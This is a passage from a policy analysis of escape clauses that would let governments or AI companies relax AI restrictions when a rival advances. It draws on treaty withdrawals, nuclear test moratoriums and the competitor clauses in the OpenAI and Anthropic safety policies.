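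Article 62 also allows a state to withdraw, even from a treaty with no exit clause, when circumstances have changed fundamentally. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an "essential basis" of their consent, and the change must "radically" transform the obligations they still have to perform.

Finke thinks an AI agreement could plausibly meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone who negotiates such an agreement today foresees that an outsider may catch up, and Article 62 excludes changes the parties foresaw. An outsider's progress also makes a limit more disadvantageous to keep but doesn't change what it requires, so a member that had promised to cap its training runs would owe the same cap as before.

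The International Court of Justice has narrowly interpreted the rule that lets a state leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the end of communism, new environmental knowledge and the project's falling economic value. The court held that these changes, even taken together, did not radically transform the obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. A government that wants the right to respond to a state outside the agreement should therefore write that right into the agreement.

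### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, about one exit for every 21 entries. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, at least one state had left 191 (3.5%). Exits are therefore fairly routine but concentrated in a small share of treaties. Many have little political meaning, as when a state drops an obsolete labour convention or replaces an old agreement with a new one. The count also leaves out withdrawal notices that states revoked before they took effect, so it understates how often states threaten to leave.

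Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examined exit clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements. Helfer reports that 60% had one. Almost all the human-rights agreements did, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most agreements in the sample were between two states, so the security figure is weak evidence about large arms-control treaties, which usually have an exit clause. It does show that governments often make security commitments without an express right to leave.

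As with trade safeguards, the option to leave makes states more willing to join. But states may also leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, so their partners will rely on the treaty less. The usual compromise is a long notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains the theory behind this compromise: the withdrawal clause protects a state against changes in external conditions, while the notice period protects it from sudden opportunism by other members.

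That theory concerns danger from a treaty partner, whereas an escape clause responds to an outsider that has promised nothing and can continue development throughout the notice period. The twelve months' notice protects the remaining members from a state that leaves, but it also delays that state's response to its rival.

| State and treaty | Date of notice | Effective date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
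| North Korea, NPT | 12 March 1993 | None: suspended on 11 June 1993 | American military exercises and biased inspectors |
| North Korea, NPT | 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003, by its own count | American hostility and a resolution by the inspectors' agency |
| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Missile and weapons threats from other states and terrorists |
| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | A Russian missile that broke the treaty |
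| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The military threat from Russia |
| Finland, landmine convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The same |
| Poland, landmine convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | The same |

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias.

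The exercise took place in most years, so the demand for inspections explains the timing better. No rival outside the treaty had made a new advance. North Korea appears to have used the clause to protect its existing programme and to bargain. Helfer notes that states often threaten to leave an agreement in order to increase their influence over its other members. Here the threat brought the United States to direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal with one day of the three-month notice period left. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

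The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, claiming that it had to give only the one day of notice left from 1993. Most lawyers would say a state that halts its withdrawal must restart the notice period, but the other members never settled the question. Finke records that many of them still do not recognise the exit, and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that have not made it disarm.

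An official could use the same tactic with an AI escape clause. A secretary might publish a finding, delay lifting the restrictions for diplomatic reasons, and then lift them a year later based on the old finding, without a new waiting period. The statute could prevent this by making unused findings expire.

### The ABM Treaty and threats from third countries

The ABM Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty stopped the government from protecting Americans against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union's obligations, had not prompted the withdrawal by breaking the treaty.

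Those outsiders were a concern. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to build a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. But in September 2000 President Clinton, who faced the same evidence, put off the decision to deploy one. His successor, George W. Bush, had campaigned for missile defence, and in May 2001 he called for the country to move beyond the treaty. The attacks of 11 September came four months later and involved no missiles. The outsiders' conduct increased support for missile defence, but the change of president explains the withdrawal better than any new event abroad.

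In 2001, Russian President Vladimir Putin called the American decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018, Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. Russia's mild reaction in 2001 was therefore a poor guide to the consequences of leaving, although some of those weapons might have appeared anyway.

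### The INF Treaty and China's freedom from limits

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by the treaty's 1991 deadline. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and NATO formally supported the charge in 2018. Russia denied it.

China had never joined the INF Treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges. By one estimate, the treaty would have outlawed 90% of its ground-launched arsenal. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited both Russia's breach and China's buildup. Defence Secretary Mattis said China was stockpiling missiles because the treaty did not bind it. In December the administration gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 it gave formal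 notice of withdrawal.

Russia's breach was the legal ground for withdrawal, and it would have been sufficient even if China had no missiles. Yet the United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after publicly accusing Russia. In 2011, three years before that accusation, John Bolton, who was national security adviser during the withdrawal, had argued that the treaty should bind China and others or end. Officials who shared his view wanted to leave because of China, and the Russian missile gave them the opportunity. Others may have cared mainly about Russia. The withdrawal notice gave only one reason, so it can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

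On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after withdrawing from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. Congress had authorised research on such a weapon in late 2017, when the government still hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. China refused to discuss limits and kept building missiles. Russia proposed a moratorium on deployment, but NATO rejected it because Russia had already deployed the disputed missile. In August 2025, Russia said it would no longer observe its own moratorium. Withdrawal freed the United States to compete with China, but six years later none of the three countries accepted limits on these missiles.

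The combination matters for an AI statute because its supporters may also have several reasons for wanting to lift the restrictions. A president who wanted to help American companies could justify lifting them by citing Chinese research that had continued unchanged for years. Requiring the official to name every substantial reason would give Congress a record to check against the administration's other statements, though the official might still not be candid.

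### The landmine exits and Russia

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines requires a state that leaves to give six months' notice and a full explanation. Russia never joined, and its forces laid vast numbers of mines after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Five states that border Russia or its ally Belarus later moved towards leaving the convention. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland announced two weeks later that it intended to leave.

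The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, are the clearest case of an exit caused by the conduct of a state outside the treaty. Finland and Poland had both joined as late as 2012, knowing that Russia had mines and would keep them. They left because Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines there. Neither government had been seeking to leave before the invasion, and both waited three years after it before deciding to withdraw.

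Even so, the threat did not force states to leave, since Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay in the convention. Its border is shorter, and its government put more weight on the ban itself. The five states that left accepted a danger to their own people, because defensive mines lie on a country's own soil and can kill civilians long after a war. A government that lifts an AI restriction despite the risk of an accident at home accepts a similar danger. But a minefield can slow an invading army regardless of what that army's own mines can do, whereas a second unrestricted AI programme may offer no protection against an accident in the first.

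Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, but a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several members objected that the text allows no suspension. In 2023, Russia had similarly suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, rather than withdraw from it. If an exit clause is too strict for the emergency it was meant to cover, a government may bypass the agreed procedure.

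### Two withdrawal clauses for an AI agreement

Finke proposes an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, and so do Scher and colleagues. Both proposals let a state withdraw over extraordinary events, but they differ on what should happen after a withdrawal.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed members | NATO states and China | A coalition led by the United States and China, eventually almost every state |
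| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties before leaving | Keep to the limits | Also prove that it will be unable to build dangerous systems |
| Chips | Stay with the departing state | Removed or disabled, for all but very small clusters |
| After leaving | Free to develop | Subject to sanctions, sabotage or attack if it develops superintelligence |

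Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre allows 12 months, but he uses the construction record of four months. That is fairly short notice by ordinary standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements with notice periods that he takes from Koremenos and Nau.

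The calculation leaves no time for detection. If a member gives notice on the day construction begins, it is released from the treaty just as a four-month project finishes. If its intelligence agencies need two months to notice the site, the outsider can train for two months before the member may respond. With a 12-month project, the same member would be released six months before construction finished. Finke acknowledges that his figure depends on construction times not changing, and that members might be able to predict an outsider's growth if they monitored chips on a large scale. Better monitoring would allow a longer notice period without increasing the risk.

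He also grades possible conditions for loosening an agreement. The extraordinary-events condition scores low on accuracy, because such events reveal little about whether AI has become safe, and low on verifiability. It scores high only on preserving sovereignty. He would keep the clause despite these faults, but only if an outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without the clause, members would rely on the five-year term, their common consent or, if a capable outsider later appeared, the uncertain protection of Article 62.

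Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so they think a state that leaves to catch up with an outsider makes the problem worse. During the twelve-month withdrawal period, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems. It must hand over or disable every networked cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. If an outsider makes progress, the draft authorises members to stop it, first through sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes.

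A state could withdraw from the agreement's institutions but would still be bound by the restriction, which removes the main reason to invoke the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues say that these duties go beyond anything they readily find in earlier treaties, and they cite North Korea as evidence that sanctions may not stop a determined state. They suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

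Enforcement would be hardest against the countries that matter most. The United States and China would be the founding members of the council that approves where the chips go. If the United States decided to leave, a president who believed the country's survival was at stake would be unlikely to surrender its chips to a council that included China. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country would also be hard to believe. Enforcement against a smaller state is more plausible, provided the United States and China still agree.

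The choice between the designs depends, as in the worked illustration, on whether leaders think a lost lead or a second dangerous programme is worse. Leaders who fear the lost lead more may find even four months too long. Those who fear the second programme more should want a slow withdrawal and use the time to try to stop the outsider.

### What changes in a domestic law

A country that restricts AI by its own decision has no treaty partners, so it has no legal duty to notify other governments or explain itself when it lifts the restrictions. Copying the supreme-interests wording into a statute would therefore carry over the permission to leave without most of the pressures that discourage leaving.

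One of those pressures is the loss of future cooperation. Schmidt, a political scientist, used records of all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that when a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members later ratify fewer agreements with it. He attributes this more to damaged relations with those members than to a general reputation for unreliability. A domestic restriction has no other members to offend, though allies might resent a state for lifting it, particularly if they had adopted similar laws. They would still have less of a grievance than treaty partners that had made concessions.

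American presidents have in practice withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. When 32 members of the House sued to stop George W. Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed Congress's consent. Presidents have no comparable power to cancel a statute, and American courts have no rule like Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that would release the government from a statute because circumstances had changed. A supreme-interests clause would let the president set aside the statute about as freely as presidents already withdraw from treaties.

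The wording of the clause would determine how closely courts could review its use. If the law let the president lift the restriction after deciding that supreme interests were in jeopardy, a court would probably leave that decision to the president's discretion. If the law instead required a cabinet secretary to find that China was carrying out a named kind of research, the finding would be easier to challenge, because federal law generally lets courts review an agency's findings but not the president's. Anyone who sued would still have to show a concrete injury, which may be difficult for a member of the public who fears an accident.

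Like the sixty days in the specimen clause, notice would still give Congress and the rival time to respond. The United States used such a period well in its 1993 talks with North Korea, but its 60-day ultimatum to Russia in 2018 failed. The American lead would also shrink during the notice period. In the earlier example of a seven-month lead and a restriction that halves American speed, three months' notice would shorten the lead by a month and a half, and twelve months' notice would shorten it by six months. If the restriction stopped American progress completely, China would catch up after seven months, before a twelve-month notice period ended.

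A domestic clause could therefore borrow the shorter notice periods and the written statement of reasons, but replace "extraordinary events" with a narrower condition, such as the start of a named research programme after the law passed. China's existing freedom from limits would then not be enough to trigger the clause. The law could require the government to send the notice to Congress and to any allied government with a matching restriction, which would have the strongest interest in questioning it. Allies with their own escape clauses would also need time to decide whether the United States lifting its restriction should count as a reason to use them.

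## Nuclear test moratoriums tied to a rival's conduct

Nuclear testing offers closer precedents than the treaties do, because the United States and the Soviet Union each at times chose on their own to stop testing and kept the right to start again if another country tested. Ending such a commitment was a separate step from resuming tests, and governments that had released themselves often did not test.

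| Release | What set it off | What the released state did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1958 | Soviet tests after talks had begun | Kept its moratorium |
| United States, December 1959 | An expiry date | Did not test for 20 months |
| Soviet Union, April 1986 | An American test | Did not test, and restored its moratorium in May |
| Soviet Union, February 1987 | An American test | Tested within the month |
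| United States, May 1998 | Indian tests | Had not tested by late 2026 |

### Eisenhower's moratorium, 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of test-ban negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested twice in the following days. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this freed the United States from its offer but that it would keep its own tests suspended for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. The moratorium would have ended after a week if the United States had responded to the Soviet tests by immediately resuming its own.

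The negotiators' main difficulty was detecting underground explosions. Experts from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system in August 1958 but had judged it largely on data from one underground shot. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a declassified record of the debate over extending the moratorium, American tests that October showed the system would work less well than the experts had thought. Eisenhower then proposed banning only atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union refused. He extended the moratorium by two months, to the end of 1959.

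Pressure to resume testing was growing by then. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, said the country could not "afford to fall behind" in nuclear techniques. In December, Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, cabled the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department list of declassified documents, he wrote that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

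In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said on 29 December that the United States would consider itself free to test from the end of the year, but would announce any resumption in advance. He blamed the lack of an agreement and the conduct of Soviet experts at the talks. No new Soviet test had prompted the decision. He said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out about 35 secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, and officials did not count them as tests. A limit on automated AI research would invite similar decisions about which small experiments fall outside it.

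The United States had declared itself free to test but held off for 20 months because Eisenhower and then Kennedy still wanted a treaty. The Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally, tested in the Sahara in February 1960 and continued into 1961. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including a 50-megaton explosion that remains the largest ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing it while diplomats were still negotiating.

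Kennedy answered with a small underground test on 15 September, but the United States did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962. The country had been legally free to resume testing but had not stayed ready to do so. That freedom also had not deterred the Soviet Union from resuming its own tests, although Soviet leaders knew that the United States was free to resume whenever it chose. Kennedy concluded that the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

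The lesson about surprise is fair, but the surprise did not decide the arms race. The United States still had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and less than two years later both countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. An AI lead of six or seven months gives much less protection against a rival that prepares in secret.

### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes the early deadlines. Gorbachev set two more later in 1986.

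| Announced | The moratorium would last until |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | The end of 1985 |
| January 1986 | 31 March 1986 |
| March 1986 | The first American test after 31 March |
| May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident | 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | The first American test of 1987 |

The Reagan administration declined to join the Soviet moratorium. Its spokesman Larry Speakes cited "rapid gains" in Soviet forces and demanded on-site measurement of tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. Some also suspected that the Soviet Union gave up little by halting its tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter, which reported NATO's view that the Soviet Union had finished testing for its new SS-24 and SS-25 missiles before it stopped. A rival can similarly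 announce a pause in AI research just after a large training run.

The March 1986 version of the moratorium was almost a pure escape clause. Gorbachev promised to refrain from testing "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The promise concerned tests after 31 March, so an American test on 22 March did not count, but the next one, on 10 April, did. A day later the Soviet government declared itself free of its commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium : Soviets to Resume A-Tests in Wake of U.S. Blasts*. It did not resume testing, however, and in May, after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, Gorbachev renewed the halt.

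By August 1986, Gorbachev had to defend the extended moratorium at home. FBIS (1986), a US government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, noticed unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public and thought he might face pressure to resume testing. *Soviet N-tests to resume*, a newspaper report from December, also reported signs that the armed forces no longer thought the political benefits outweighed the military drawbacks.

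A secret note to the Communist Party's Central Committee supports that reading. Zaykov, Sokolov, Dobrynin and colleagues (1986), in *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, to test at roughly the pre-moratorium rate, and to stop again whenever the United States did. The resumption would thus be limited in scale and easy to reverse. Their stated aim was to keep the foreign-policy benefit of having stopped. The accompanying draft decision, the CPSU Central Committee's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), has ten points, eight of which deal with diplomacy and publicity. The tenth orders officials to propose a test programme within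 a week.

The United States carried out a nuclear test on 3 February 1987. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that Soviet officials told American scientists who had been monitoring the main Soviet test site to switch off their equipment for at least three days. The Soviet Union tested on 26 February. It carried out 23 tests that year, compared with 27 in 1984, so the government kept roughly to the planned rate.

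American conduct can't explain when Gorbachev ended the moratorium. In December, the Soviet government publicly counted 24 American tests since the halt began, or about three every two months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Gorbachev could have cited almost any of them as a reason to resume testing. He kept the moratorium while it earned him support abroad, and ended it when that support no longer seemed worth the military disadvantage. The United States did not stop testing in response, but the repeated deadlines let him maintain the moratorium for 18 months.

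### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment

The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later. In 1992 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell that stopped American testing for nine months and then allowed up to 15 tests before the end of September 1996. It banned testing after that unless a foreign state conducted a test after the same date. President George H.W. Bush disliked the limits but signed the spending bill that contained them.

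The government conducted none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the halt on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but never approved one.

The permanent ban that followed, *Testing of nuclear weapons* in the U.S. Code, provides that "no underground test of nuclear weapons may be conducted by the United States" after 30 September 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one does, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

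The moratorium's escape clause lacks almost every safeguard in the specimen AI clause. A single test by any foreign state, including an ally or a country with no way to threaten the United States, lifts the whole prohibition, and nothing restores it. The text does not define a nuclear test. It requires no finding, so no official has to weigh evidence, inform Congress or wait. Other rules still applied after the prohibition was lifted. The 1963 treaty continued to ban tests in the atmosphere, a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Congress had forbidden spending to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere.

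India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, ending an American ban that had lasted just over 19 months. Pakistan tested at the end of the month. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, when there was no longer a ban to lift. The United States imposed sanctions but did not respond to any of these tests with one of its own.

### What an automatic lapse leaves unsettled

The advantage of an automatic lapse is that no official can suppress or invent a finding. It works best when everyone can see the event that triggers it. India announced its tests, and seismic stations around the world recorded the largest explosion, but not the small ones that India reported two days later.

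The disadvantage is that nobody has to state whether the law still applies. In December 2025 Congress moved the provision to another part of the U.S. Code and kept the wording and the 1996 date (*Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2025). It therefore re-enacted the prohibition even though India had met the condition for lifting it 27 years earlier. The most natural reading is that no statutory ban remains, though a lawyer could argue that Congress would not re-enact a provision that has no effect. A published finding in 1998 on whether the condition had been met would have settled the matter.

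This uncertainty did little harm while only the government could test, but AI companies would decide for themselves whether a restriction still applied. If a statute lifted a ban on automated AI research once a Chinese company did this work, an American developer could read a Chinese technical paper, conclude that the ban had lapsed and start. A court might disagree a year later, when the new model was already in use. A clause that binds private companies therefore needs an official finding more than the nuclear clause did.

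### Why the United States did not test

By its own count, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by 1992, more than half of the world total, so it had much less to learn from another one. In 1993 Clinton started the stockpile stewardship programme, which checks weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The weapons laboratories have performed 34 such experiments since testing stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The directors of the three laboratories must assess the arsenal every year. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

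Diplomacy was another reason not to test. The United States had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, and a country that signs a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join. When India tested, Clinton was asking the Senate to approve the treaty and other governments to sign it. An American test would have wrecked both efforts. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but no president has since withdrawn the US signature.

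The United States also had little military need to test. Indian, Pakistani and North Korean devices did not threaten its advantage, and an American test might have given larger rivals an excuse to test too. Specialists cited in Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States carried out a full test, other nations would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

Even a president who wanted a test would have had to wait. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision. NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules would cause more of the delay than technical preparation, although a president can declare an emergency and waive them. Congress can also withhold money. In 2020 the Senate's annual defence bill included $10 million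 to prepare for a test, while the House voted to forbid spending on one. The final bill contained neither provision, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

All these reasons supported the same decision, so the record doesn't show how much each one mattered. In 1998 stockpile stewardship was five years old and largely unproven, so diplomacy and the lack of military need probably mattered more then, and confidence in the science came later. By 2018 official policy tied testing to the state of American weapons instead of the rival's conduct. The United States would test only if the safety and effectiveness of its own arsenal required it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

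### The testing order of October 2025

President Trump again tied US nuclear testing to rivals' conduct on 30 October 2025, when he ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department tests warheads, and that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of the missiles that carry the weapons. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

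In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had still not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. He also repeated the accusation that Russia and China had secretly tested, and said this put a country that did not test at an "intolerable disadvantage".

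The public evidence for that charge is weak. The administration alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur in June 2020. China denies it, and data from the test-ban treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty provides for short-notice inspections that might resolve such a dispute, but they can't take place until it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States.

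The specimen AI clause would have required an official to publish a finding on Lop Nur, and the public evidence would probably not have been clear and convincing. Trump needed no finding, because the Indian tests of 1998 had already lifted the prohibition. Nobody had used that release for a generation, but it was still available to Trump, who wanted it for a different reason. If the release had expired after 180 days, he would have had to prove a new foreign test or ask Congress to change the law.

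As of late November 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion in response to the order. On 30 September NNSA (2026) reported an underground experiment in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small foreign tests. When Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, it promised not to test as long as the United States did not. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, said on 15 November that Russia would answer any test with proportionate measures. Four days later Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date and announced no arms-control talks.

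One American test could therefore set off several others. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, warned of a "domino effect" in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes amending the 1992 clause so that the head of the NNSA must certify a technical need before any test. That would add a condition based on American needs to the existing one, which is based on another country's actions.

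### Whether AI developers would hold back

The weapons laboratories held back because they could not test on their own authority, not because they were cautious by nature. Brown urged resumption in 1959, and in 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore lobbied President Carter against a complete test ban. Stockpile stewardship later gave the laboratories well-funded work that did not require testing. For the 2026 financial year, NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the main research programme that supports stewardship, $1.1 billion more than a year earlier.

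| | Nuclear testing after 1998 | Automated AI research after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to resume | The president, with money from Congress | Each developer |
| Time needed | 24 to 36 months | Probably days or weeks, since the chips and staff are in place |
| Gain from resuming | Small, after 1,054 tests | A better product and faster research |
| Cost of waiting | Little, with other work funded | Customers and investors may go to a competitor |

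On each of these points, an AI developer has more reason to use its permission quickly. Having more decision-makers also makes it less likely that all of them will hold back. If four companies may resume and each has an independent 70% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice the choices would not be independent, because once one company resumed, the others would have a stronger reason to follow.

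Commercial pressure does not always stop companies from holding back. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in 2026, but it did so after failures in its own systems. That is weak evidence about what a company would do if it thought its systems were under control and the government had just announced that China was moving ahead. A leading developer might also fear that resuming would give Chinese labs more to copy, much as nuclear specialists fear that American tests would help rivals. But the company would keep the revenue from resuming, and most of the loss would fall on the country as a whole.

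Congress could recreate for AI some of the obstacles that kept the United States from testing nuclear weapons. The escape clause could let an official approve projects individually, each with its own safety review, instead of letting every licensed developer start on the sixtieth day. Congress could confine the restricted research to a government programme, so that no company directly gained a product from it. It could also pay for research on controlling AI systems during the restriction. This would give developers another use for their staff and chips, but the funding would have to be very large to compete with the expected profits.

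Each obstacle would make a mistaken release less harmful, but it would also weaken the clause as a threat, because a rival could expect years of reviews and budget disputes after a finding.

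## Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have had safety policies since 2023 that commit them to precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. Both now have escape clauses that can relax a commitment in response to a competitor's actions. Each company judges whether its own clause's condition is met, and it can rewrite both the commitment and the condition. These clauses are therefore weaker than a statute, but they show which terms developers choose when they write their own.

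### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability needs them during development too. The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own requirements in that capability area. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what the company must do first:

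- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The condition on overall risk makes sense for misuse. If a competitor's model will help anyone build a weapon, attackers can use that model instead of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm. This reasoning fails for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a second such model adds a second danger. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it fears a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow, and a competitor's acceleration would not make OpenAI's own safer. If OpenAI applies the clause honestly, it should seldom loosen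 limits on automated AI research.

Staying above a competitor does not guarantee a fixed level of safety. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 9 out of 10 and a competitor's score 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be the more careful company. If the competitor then fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3, a third of its original score. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI compares the risk after each reduction with the risk before the competitor's first release.

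When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This gives OpenAI a less visible way to accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without invoking the clause, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. Trade law has the same weakness when it offers an easy exception alongside a demanding one.

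Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical review, called the clause good. The reviewer did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors, but thought that a promise to announce the change was better than no promise, and that the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

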